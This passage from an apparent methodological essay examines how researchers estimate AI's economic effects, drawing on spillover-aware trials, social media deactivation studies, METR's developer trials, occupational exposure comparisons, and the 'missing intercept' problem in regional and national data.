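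If the company had randomised agents instead, some of the apparent gain might have come from agents with the copilot taking clients from colleagues without it. Comparing neighbourhoods cancels that out. But buyers can look for homes in more than one part of a city. If faster service drew them into the treated neighbourhoods, homes elsewhere would have sold more slowly, and the trial would overstate the copilot's effect when every agent has it. Cong and colleagues mostly discuss the opposite possibility, that untreated places also benefit and the estimates are too low. The trial's results cannot distinguish the two, because it treated half the neighbourhoods of a single city and did not vary the share.

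The researchers checked the result against the copilot's launch in 18 other cities. Using difference-in-differences, they compared districts where clients already made many deals through the app, and so had more contact with the copilot, with districts where they made few. Where the share of app deals was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of a sale within three months rose by about 4 percentage points more, and prices rose by 1% more. If the effect grows in proportion to that share, prices would rise by about 4.5% in the average district, where about 45% of deals went through the app. That is close to the Jinan result, but buyers' search time would fall by only about 11%, compared with 36% in Jinan. The two methods gave the same direction for every effect but different estimates of how much faster the market became.

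The comparison across cities also addresses another doubt about the Jinan results. Agents there lost a tool they had used for a few weeks, and their annoyance may have made the blocked neighbourhoods look worse. Agents in the other 18 cities kept the copilot once they had it.

Even a correct estimate of the whole market's response does not show who gained. Sellers sold faster and at higher prices, so buyers paid more. Cong and colleagues interpret the shorter searches and better ratings as signs that buyers found more suitable homes. They found no significant change in the number of sales and did not attempt a full accounting of gains and losses.

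### Leaving Facebook alone or together

Social media is the clearest precedent for a technology whose effects on a person depend on who else uses it. If one student quits a platform, their friends still arrange parties there, but if the whole college quits, students may arrange them some other way. Trials on individual users can measure only the effect of quitting alone.

Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with a control group, users who deactivated gained about an hour a day and reported slightly better well-being (0.09 standard deviations). They also knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised.

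Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger version with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the others $25 to stay off for one. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) reports that leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online, but had effects close to zero on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy, with narrow margins of error. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025) reports that leaving improved users' moods slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

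The near-zero effect on polarisation does not show that Facebook left American politics unchanged. The 2024 paper notes that eliminating a platform could affect how people get information and what news organisations cover. Someone who quits for six weeks still lives among people who read Facebook and watches television made by journalists who follow it. If Facebook had polarised everybody through the news, those who quit and those who stayed would be equally polarised, and the trial would find no difference.

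Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and then spread from college to college, which allows a comparison between whole groups. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates to a health survey that many American colleges had been running since 2000. They compared the change in students' answers at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect that other research attributes to losing a job.

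This study includes effects on students who never opened an account, and it doesn't depend on who volunteers. But it assumes that mental health at the early and late colleges would have moved in parallel without Facebook. The method was also usable only briefly, because within a few years no colleges were still waiting for Facebook, and in September 2006 the site opened to the general public.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked college students to put a price on the two situations. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for themselves and the other students all to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Researchers who asked only what users would accept to quit, as conventional surveys do, would have valued TikTok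 at $59 a month per user, although many users would have preferred a world without it. Like the hundred firms that each did better by adopting AI but all ended up poorer, the students had individual reasons to join something they would collectively have paid to end. These amounts are the students' own estimates, though, and they may have misjudged how a month without the platforms would feel.

In December 2025 Australia began to enforce a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major social media platforms, which tests the effect of restricting access for a whole country's young teenagers at once. The government announced in January 2026 that the platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. That figure measures enforcement, not how many children left, since one child may have held several accounts or opened a new one. Measuring the effect on children's well-being requires a comparison group,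 and each candidate has a flaw. Australians aged 16 and 17 still have access, but some of their friends and siblings have lost it. Teenagers in New Zealand are less exposed to the rule's effects, but changes in their schools or economy may also affect their well-being. The rule also applies everywhere in Australia at once, so there is only one treated country.

Careful studies have therefore not settled the dispute over social media. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media harmed young people partly by changing childhood for whole peer groups, so trials on individual users will miss much of the damage. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that the evidence linking social media to the rise in teenage mental illness is weak. Both sides can accept all the estimates above, because the deactivation trials concern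 adults who each left on their own for a few weeks, and the college study concerns the Facebook of 2004 to 2006, before smartphones and recommendation algorithms changed what users saw. The estimates are all below a tenth of a standard deviation, but this similarity doesn't settle whether group effects are small, because the studies differ in population, outcome and duration.

### When people refuse to go without

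Both kinds of trial need people who will do without the technology. In the 2020 election study, Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 52,821 agreed to take part and deactivate their accounts for the payment offered. The results come from people who could be persuaded to leave, and these may be the people who lose the least by leaving. This problem has already made one trial of AI tools unreliable.

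METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they needed to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

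In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It enrolled 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

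Trials can underestimate how much time AI saves when developers withhold tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average saving of 30%. If she leaves out those four because she won't do them by hand, the trial will find a saving of 10%, however many developers like her it enrols. METR therefore treats its estimates as a likely lower bound on the speed-up. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the error, but they include the heaviest users of AI, the group people most want to know about.

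Some of the trouble came from the trial's terms. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven some people away. Other problems would arise at any rate of pay. Developers running several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task took, and some chose different kinds of task when they had AI. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop people choosing between tasks but make it even harder to recruit those who depend on AI.

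A company that controls a tool can avoid refusals by switching it off without asking users, as the platform did in Jinan. That worked in 2019 partly because, as Cong and colleagues note, chatbots that could have replaced the tool were not yet widespread. An agent who lost a copilot today could paste a client's message into a general chatbot on her phone. The experiment would then compare one AI tool with another, and researchers would learn little from it about the effect of AI itself.

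### Trials of tools that have since been replaced

Group trials are slow because spillovers take time to develop. In Kenya the typical household answered the final survey 19 months after the payments were due to begin. AI tools, unlike cash, change in that time. Results can also take years to appear. The polarisation findings were published three and a half years after the 2020 election. The Jinan trial ended around the start of 2020, but the paper's first draft is dated July 2025. By then, the trial's copilot, which could recommend homes and suggest scripted replies, belonged to an earlier generation of AI.

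METR worked much faster, but the AI tools it studied still changed between its two trials. Ten developers took part in both, and their estimated result went from a slowdown to a speed-up in less than a year. Part of that change may come from the withheld tasks and lower pay, or from chance, but METR thinks it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025. Using the first result to predict AI's effect on programming in 2026 would probably have given the wrong sign.

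An old trial can still be useful if some of what it measured changes more slowly than the tool. For example, how far home buyers will travel to another neighbourhood depends on the buyers and the city. A trial that measures such responses separately may help researchers predict the spillovers from a new tool, whereas a single total effect applies only to the tool tested. Researchers could also gain time if governments chose to stagger the release of AI by region.

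### What reaches every group at once

Group trials have a missing intercept too, however well researchers design them. The Kenya study compares villages with more cash nearby to villages with less, so it cannot detect a price rise common to the whole study area. Egger and colleagues think any such rise was small, because the price effects they could detect were very local.

A nationwide programme would have effects that the Kenyan trial was too small to cause. The payments came to less than 0.1% of Kenya's output and the donors lived elsewhere, so nobody in the area paid a tax to fund them, and the central bank had no reason to react. That made the local multiplier easier to interpret. But a government that gave the same sum to every poor household in Kenya would have to raise the money, and its spending might change interest rates and the exchange rate, which would affect every village.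 The figure of $2.50 for each dollar does not include these effects.

Park and Yang (2026) analyse this situation formally in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification*. In their model, treating a larger share of people has a direct effect on those people, a local effect through neighbours and a global effect through something everyone shares, such as a price. For a small increase in that share, the total effect is the sum of the three. A researcher who records only how many neighbours were treated will still estimate the local effect correctly in a large sample, even when there is also a global effect. This is reassuring about the Kenyan estimates as far as they go, but they could omit a large global effect without looking wrong.

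Some markets have no natural divisions. Everyone who sells on a national platform may face the same price, and then no way of grouping sellers will keep the treated from affecting the rest. In *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, Munro, Wager and Xu (2023) propose an ordinary trial on individuals for such markets, but one that also varies the fees buyers and sellers pay by small random amounts, to learn how people respond to prices. Suppose that AI leads freelancers to offer 10% more work, and that each 1% fall in price closes 2 percentage points of the gap between supply and demand. The price must then fall by 5%. If each 1% fall reduces a freelancer's earnings by 1.5%, the price effect is a loss of 7.5%, which researchers can subtract from the gain measured in the trial.

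A platform can vary its own fees in this way, but nobody can vary a whole country's wages. The method also assumes that other people's treatment affects a person only through prices, and AI may affect people in many other ways. People in every region use the same few language models, so when a company retrains one, treated and untreated towns change on the same day. A court ruling on copyright or a national exam board's ban on AI in coursework applies to both groups of towns. News of layoffs at software firms may put teenagers off programming even in towns where no employer uses AI.

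The only larger groups available are countries. There are few of them, and they trade with one another, use the same models and often copy one another's laws. Even if some governments agreed to keep AI out, their citizens would still buy foreign goods and read foreign writing made with it, and compete with foreign firms that use it.

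## What do comparisons between occupations, firms and regions show?

Researchers who cannot withhold AI from anyone can still compare groups with different exposure to it. Programmers use it more than roofers, some firms adopted it years before their rivals, and some cities depend heavily on office work that it can do. Nobody assigned these differences at random, so a plain comparison of programmers' employment with roofers' would mix AI's effect with the other differences between the two trades. Difference-in-differences removes the other differences that stay constant by comparing the change over time in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed one.

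The 19% shortfall of young workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the payroll records rests on such a comparison. In percentage points, the gap between the two groups' growth is 21 (a fall of 11% against a rise of 10%). Any such gap has three parts:

gap = (AI's effect on the exposed group) − (AI's effect on the less exposed group) + (gap that would have opened without AI).

Suppose that AI reduced the more exposed group's growth by 12 points and raised the less exposed group's by 3, and that the more exposed group would have grown 6 points more slowly than the other even without AI. The gap in growth between the groups would be −12 − 3 − 6 = −21 points. A researcher who took this gap as AI's effect on exposed jobs would overstate the effect by 75%. That interpretation assumes that the groups would have grown at the same rate without AI and that AI did not affect the less exposed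 group.

Total employment can also grow when there is a gap between groups. In the same records, employment at all ages rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who call all their results descriptive, find no evidence of economy-wide displacement.

### Would the groups have moved in parallel?

Nobody can observe how young programmers and young cooks would have fared after 2022 without AI. Researchers can only check whether the two groups moved together before then, and in the payroll records they did not. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when the pandemic hit hands-on work harder than desk work, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points,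 of which roughly 13 reverse the earlier rise and 17 are a decline below the 2018–19 level.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the fall were only the boom unwinding, it should have stopped once the gap was back at its old level, which it was by about November 2022. It continued for more than three years. That is a good argument against a temporary pandemic effect, but it does not rule out another lasting cause that began at about the same time.

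Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, raise interest rates as an alternative explanation for the weak hiring of young people. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates. Their estimate of the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI hardly moved, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

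Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many jobs that suit remote work also suit AI, and young people may learn less, and so be less attractive to hire, when their colleagues work from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens substantially after accounting for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll analysis, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. The two teams used different data and defined junior workers differently, and nobody has yet established which difference explains the conflicting results.

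Among people aged 41 to 49, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 3 points faster than in the least exposed fifth, a difference indistinguishable from zero. A general slump in demand for software should have hurt 45-year-old programmers as well as 23-year-olds, so the cause must mainly affect the young. AI could do that by taking over junior tasks, but so could lost schooling, remote work or a general reluctance to hire, which most hurts people looking for a first job.

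Researchers can use partial identification to gauge how much these doubts matter. Suppose the groups could have drifted apart after 2022, for reasons unrelated to AI, by as much as they did in the pandemic, 13 points in either direction. The 18-point gap would then be compatible with an AI effect of 5 to 31 points, before allowing for sampling error. Unrelated drift could explain the whole gap only if it were about 1.4 times as large as the pandemic's. How plausible that is remains a matter of judgment, but people who disagree about AI's effect can at least debate a single number.

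### Do other data agree?

The payroll company's clients are larger than the average American firm, and AI-exposed jobs make up a larger share of the sample than of the national workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was −13.2 points in the payroll data but only −2.2 points in the survey (confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1).

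The two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, however, exposed occupations fell 7.4 points behind in the payroll data but pulled 24.5 points ahead in the survey. Some of the discrepancy may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey to account for immigration. Young people who no longer find work at the payroll company's clients may also be finding it at other firms. Part of the payroll gap would then reflect a move between employers, as when the French job-search programme helped some applicants at the expense of others.

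Tucker's Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (2026) used different records and also found fewer young people entering exposed work. California's unemployment claims contain suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees, which the payroll data do not show. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, a report from the Budget Lab at Yale University by Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), found that the mix of American occupations was changing slightly faster than when earlier computer technologies spread. However, the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT's release. This result does not rule out a serious problem for new graduates, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and large changes in their employment could have little effect on the overall mix.

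Comparisons between firms can measure the effects of adopting AI more directly, since two firms may employ the same occupations when only one has adopted the tools. The 2025 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, linked their answers to official records, and compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. It found average effects on earnings and recorded hours close to zero, with confidence intervals that ruled out effects larger than 1%. This precision makes the result informative, because a small study that finds no effect may have missed a large one.

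The Danish and American findings can both be right, because earnings and hours describe people who have jobs, while the American gap comes mostly from reduced hiring. American base pay also differs little by exposure. Comparisons between firms can mislead because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already be growing faster. Firms that freeze hiring because they expect AI also count as non-adopters. In Denmark, collective agreements shape pay at many workplaces, so any effect of AI on those agreements would reach adopters and non-adopters alike and would not show up in the comparison.

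The American gap also varies by state. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, and the fall was smallest in the states that use it least. This pattern would appear if AI caused the decline, but it would also appear if heavy users of AI live in states with large technology industries and those industries were struggling for other reasons.

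### What counts as exposed?

All these comparisons require a way to rank occupations by exposure to AI. The payroll study's main ranking uses GPT-4's ratings of how much language models like it could help with each task in a government catalogue of occupations. Other rankings are based on actual use, and sort people's conversations with a chatbot by the tasks involved. Anthropic's economists combined the two approaches in the measure behind their finding on young people's job starts.

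Usage records describe chatbot users, who differ from the workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those through its service for businesses, but only 3.4% of American workers. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of workers and 0.7% of conversations. Usage records may also miss the people AI harms most, such as a translator who has lost her clients to AI and no longer asks a chatbot for help with translations.

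Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of exposure measure matters by repeating the same analysis with ten different measures. They used 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024 to estimate whether people in more exposed occupations became less likely to be employed after 2022, relative to people in less exposed ones. The estimated effect on employment was negative with all ten measures, but the largest effect was 1.9 times the smallest. With Anthropic's combined measure, the chance of being employed fell by 0.14 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure.

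When Yin and Ogut used only consumer conversations with Claude, the estimated effect was 0.12 points with Anthropic's earliest batch of data and 0.22 with its latest. They attribute the increase to changes in who was using Claude, for example after the launch of its coding tool. The models also improved over the fourteen months the batches cover, so some of the increase may reflect a real change in which work AI can do. Correcting for the mix of occupations among users removed only about half of the variation between batches.

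Yin and Ogut found that the sign of the relationship between exposure and employment depended on which conversations they used to rebuild Anthropic's combined measure. With consumer conversations, higher exposure was associated with lower employment. With business conversations from the same months, it was associated with slightly higher employment, though that estimate was not statistically significant.

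Their correction is simple. For each occupation they calculate

ψ = (share of the platform's conversations) / (share of national employment)

and divide the occupation's exposure score by it. For computing occupations in the consumer data, ψ is about 32 / 3.4 = 9.4, so their scores shrink a great deal. For food preparation it is about 0.08, so those scores grow. The correction changes which jobs look most exposed. Statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries lead the original ranking, and customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead the corrected one.

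With the corrected scores, the estimated effect of a standard deviation of exposure on Anthropic's combined measure falls from 0.14 percentage points to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. On a measure built from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, the estimate falls from 0.19 to 0.11 and remains significant. Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range.

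The correction cannot adjust for differences in tasks within occupations, so the range depends on the assumption that chatbot users are unrepresentative in the same direction within occupations as they are between them. If computing occupations are over-represented among users, but programmers bring Claude only the unusual problems that AI is least able to take over, the two distortions would work in opposite directions and the true effect could lie outside the range. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because no existing data link a representative sample of workers to the detailed tasks they do.

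The range also covers only the uncertainty from who uses the platform. It would be too narrow if exposed occupations were already on a different trend from less exposed ones before 2022. Yin and Ogut found no significant sign of this in one test of seven exposure measures, but six of ten measures failed a fuller test.

Yin and Ogut also applied their correction to the US government's forecasts of job growth from 2024 to 2034. Anthropic had found that each standard deviation of additional exposure was associated with 0.70 percentage points less projected growth, and the correction reduced this to 0.38. Results with other exposure measures ranged from 1.50 points less growth to 1.74 points more. With a survey in which workers reported their own AI use, greater exposure was associated with 1.67 points more growth. These figures are all based on forecasts, which are weaker evidence about AI than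 what has already happened to exposed occupations.

The finding about young workers depends less on the choice of measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure rankings, and employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13% with each one. However, four of those rankings rate what AI could do and tend to place the same kinds of office work at the top, so the agreement among the five is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

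### When a government switches AI off

Researchers would rely less on exposure scores if an event outside their control gave AI to some people and not to others. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, and one occurred in Italy in 2023. On 31 March, the country's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. Italian programmers lost a tool that programmers elsewhere in Europe kept, for reasons unrelated to programming.

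In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing website, in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered, while their use of tools for getting round internet restrictions rose. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they followed more than 36,000 users and found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban began, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

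Because the ban covered all of Italy, it could in principle have shown how people and firms respond when everyone around them also loses AI. But it lasted only four weeks, too short for firms to change hiring or for wages to adjust. Many Italians evaded it, and other AI tools remained available. Programmers who had relied on ChatGPT for a few months may also have coped worse at first than programmers who had never had it. The ban therefore provides evidence mainly about the disruption of losing a tool, and little about what Italy's economy would be like without AI.

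### Why a gap between regions is not a national effect

Even a perfect natural experiment that separated regions would leave the missing intercept. A small equation shows exactly what disappears. Suppose that the change in employment in region i depends on its own exposure to AI, xᵢ, and on the average exposure across the country, X:

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + γX + εᵢ.

Here β is the effect of a region's own exposure, and γ is the effect that the whole country's exposure has on every region. The term α stands for national influences unrelated to AI, and εᵢ for local influences that average out to zero. Averaging over all regions gives the national change,

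Y = α + (β + γ)X,

so AI changes national employment by (β + γ)X. But subtracting the national average from one region's change gives

yᵢ − Y = β(xᵢ − X) + εᵢ.

The term γX drops out because it is the same for every region. A comparison of regions therefore estimates β and gives no information about γ.

With AI, γ could have either sign. Cheaper services could raise employment everywhere by leaving people with more to spend. Employment could fall everywhere if workers who lose jobs in one city compete for jobs in others, or if firms in every region postpone hiring. The table shows three invented countries, each with β = −10 and two regions of equal size, one with exposure of 0.6 and the other with 0.2.

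| γ | AI's effect in the more exposed region | AI's effect in the less exposed region | Gap | National effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +15 | 0% | +4% | −4 points | +2% |
| 0 | −6% | −2% | −4 points | −4% |
| −10 | −10% | −6% | −4 points | −8% |

The gap is the same in all three countries, although AI creates jobs in one and destroys them in the others. A researcher cannot tell the countries apart by checking whether employment rose or fell in the less exposed region. Employment there also depends on α, which includes interest rates, immigration and the recovery from the pandemic, and the data show only the combined result.

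The payroll figures for young workers can also be read in different ways. The more exposed occupations held about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. By June 2026, total employment in that age group had fallen by 1.9%. If AI did not affect the less exposed occupations, and the more exposed ones would otherwise have grown by 10% as the less exposed ones did, total employment would have grown by 10%. On that reading, AI has made young people's employment about 11% lower than it would have been.

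If instead every young person whom AI kept out of an exposed occupation found work in a less exposed one, employment without AI would have fallen by 1.9% in both groups of occupations. AI would have moved roughly 5% of the age group from exposed to less exposed work without changing total employment. Both accounts assume parallel trends and fit the payroll figures exactly. AI's effect on total employment could also lie between the two, or outside that range if AI raised or lowered hiring everywhere.

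### The China shock

Economists have argued about this problem for more than a decade in connection with Chinese imports, which grew rapidly in the United States from the 1990s. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared local labour markets where factories competed with Chinese goods to those where they did not. In their main specification, import competition explains a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period they studied. To get from regional gaps to a national figure, they multiplied the estimated effect of exposure by the national growth in imports, which amounts to assuming that γ is zero. Albrecht puts the resulting loss at roughly 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, and notes that the researchers offered it as a benchmark.

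Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2023), in *General Equilibrium Effects in Space*, used the same data to look for effects that cross regional boundaries. Employment and wages grew more slowly in places close to others that faced heavy import competition, even after accounting for their own exposure. Places that bought more of the cheaper Chinese goods did not gain jobs as a result. In the researchers' model, which includes these links, a region's firms become more productive when more firms are nearby, so losing one factory weakens others. They concluded that Chinese competition eliminated around 3 million jobs between 1990 and 2007.

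Albrecht's article gives a lower total of 2.2 million for the same team's work. Adão and colleagues report that earlier models of linked regions predicted effects about a tenth as large as their own. Those models left out the productivity gains from having other firms nearby, and assumed that wages have little or no effect on people's willingness to work.

A model by Lyon and Waugh gives the opposite sign. According to Albrecht, it allows people across the country to change how much they work, and it implies that trade with China added about 1.5 million jobs. Albrecht says Lyon and Waugh acknowledge that comparisons between regions cannot identify this nationwide response. It comes from the model's assumptions.

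Ugolini (2026) also includes links between regions, using the American network of roads, railways, waterways and air routes to estimate the cost of trade between 722 local labour markets. Factories in less affected regions gained customers from factories that shrank, and allowing for this reduced the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs by about 60%. Adão and colleagues instead found that links between regions made the damage worse.

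| Estimate | What it assumes about other regions | Effect on American jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | No effect on them | About 1.5 million lost, in manufacturing |
| Adão and colleagues, 2023 version | Losses spread to nearby regions | About 3 million lost |
| Lyon and Waugh, according to Albrecht | People everywhere change how much they work | About 1.5 million gained |
| Ugolini | Less affected regions gain customers | Manufacturing loss about 60% smaller than without spillovers |

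Autor and colleagues and Ugolini measure manufacturing jobs, while the other studies in the table measure all employment. A country can lose factory jobs and gain more jobs elsewhere, but this difference in scope does not account for the gap between 3 million jobs lost and 1.5 million gained. Researchers have studied Chinese import competition for years, and its regional differences are unusually well documented. AI has spread more evenly and for a shorter time, so there is less reason to expect regional comparisons alone to reveal its national effect.

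### Recovering the missing intercept

Adão and colleagues recover part of γ because the spillovers they study are stronger between some regions than others. Letting each of the 722 labour markets affect every other in its own way would mean estimating over half a million separate effects from only 722 outcomes. They reduce these to a few unknowns by assuming a particular model of trade, and they also assume that differences between industries in Chinese export growth were as good as random.

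*The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2023) uses evidence from a different event to estimate the economy-wide effects that such comparisons miss. When a government sends every household a cheque, comparing households that received different amounts shows how much of the money people spend, but not how this spending affects prices, wages and interest rates for everyone. If a dollar of household spending has the same knock-on effects as a dollar of government spending, researchers can estimate those effects from past changes in government budgets and add them to the household result. For example, if recipients spend 30 cents of each dollar, and 30 cents of extra government spending reduces private spending by 5 cents through higher interest rates, the national effect would be 25 cents per dollar.

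The method works only if households and the government buy goods that the economy can supply equally easily, the government finances both kinds of spending in the same way, and the cheques do not change how much people want to work. Applying it to AI would require a past event that had the same knock-on effects and a long enough history to study. A fall in demand for office workers might match the effects of the layoffs, but not those of the lower costs and new products that AI brings at the same time, which affect prices and spending in the opposite direction.

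Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, avoid the need for an equivalent event by using regional differences to infer when the national shock happened. Their example is government spending, which tends to rise more in Virginia than in Wisconsin when the national total rises. Earlier research had estimated how much a state's output grows when spending there increases. If spending and output in Virginia both rise relative to Wisconsin's, in the proportion those estimates predict, a national spending shock has probably occurred. With data on many states and years, researchers can trace the shock over time and see how national output changed each time it occurred.

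In a simple model that illustrates the problem, a dollar of extra government spending in a state raises that state's output by a dollar. If government spending rises across the whole country, the central bank raises interest rates to hold down inflation, and people everywhere spend less. The national gain is then 1 − θ dollars for each dollar spent, where θ lies between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.4, output in states that receive an extra dollar rises by a dollar relative to other states, but the country gains only 60 cents.

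To recover θ from data, Matthes and colleagues must assume that the regional estimates are right, that the main shocks to the economy are unrelated to one another, and that a small number of common influences explain why regions move together. They can relax the first assumption by treating the regional estimates as probable values instead of fixed ones. Using quarterly data for American counties, they found that stock-market wealth had large and significant effects on national employment and total wages. When they applied the method to government spending, using annual data for states, it estimated the spending shock precisely but gave little information about its national effect.

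Applying this method to AI would require many separate shocks of different sizes that arrive independently of other events. Instead, use of generative AI has risen almost continuously since late 2022, coinciding with the end of the pandemic and the swing in interest rates. A model release might serve as a shock, but most firms take months to adopt a new model, and by then its successor has often appeared. Annual data on American states were not enough to estimate the national effect of government spending precisely, even though spending has risen and fallen for decades, and the record of generative AI covers only a few years.

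## Can national statistics from before and after AI show its effect?

Comparing a country with its own past includes the missing intercept that comparisons between regions leave out. In the equation for regional employment, the national change was Y = α + (β + γ)X. If the pre-AI trend would have continued without AI, that trend equals α, and subtracting it from the observed change leaves (β + γ)X, AI's full national effect.

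This method is called trend projection, and it needs no untreated group. A researcher picks a period before AI, fits a line to it, extends the line to the present and calculates

estimated effect = observed value − projected value.

Crane and Soto's straight line for coder employment was a projection of this kind. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, describe another, which treats American spending on computers above its pre-2023 trend as the AI buildout. They warn that such estimates may become less reliable over time, because other trends also push spending away from its earlier path.

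The answer also depends on which past period the researcher uses to project growth without AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the growth of American labour productivity (output per hour worked) at about 2.4% a year since 2022. The average was 1.3% from 2013 to 2019, 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, and 2.3% between the Second World War and 2006. AI might therefore explain a rise of about one point over either of the later periods, but there is almost no rise to explain over the postwar average.

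### Detection and attribution

Climate scientists, who also have only one world to study, distinguish detection, which is testing whether something has changed by more than chance would explain, from attribution, which is finding what caused the change. For attribution, they rely partly on patterns that only one cause would produce. For example, greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both.

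The fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, is easy to detect, but its causes are hard to separate. Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026), a blog post, points out that the site had been in decline for over a decade, with problems that predate chatbots. AI has surely added to the decline, but comparing today's traffic with the site's best years would overstate AI's effect by including losses that began long before it.

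### How long would a change in growth take to show?

National productivity growth is so erratic that detection alone can take decades. Suppose that growth in any one year varies around its trend with a standard deviation of σ, that years are independent, and that AI permanently raises the trend by d points. The average over n years then has a standard error of σ/√n. To keep false alarms to 5%, that average must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from the old trend. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true shift must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So d must be 2.8 × σ/√n, which gives

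n = (2.8 × σ / d)².

A reasonable round figure for σ is 1.5 points. Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* found in 2006 that the standard deviation of annualized quarterly growth since 1947 was nearly 4 points. If quarters are independent, growth from one calendar year to the next would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

The formula assumes that we know the old trend exactly. Researchers must estimate it from m earlier years, so the standard error becomes σ × √(1/n + 1/m). The last column of the table uses m = 12, the length in years of the 2007 to 2019 business cycle.

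| Rise in yearly growth | Years to detect it, old trend known | Years to detect it, old trend estimated from 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 71 | Never |
| 1 point | 18 | Never |
| 1.5 points | 8 | 23 |
| 3 points | 2 | 3 |

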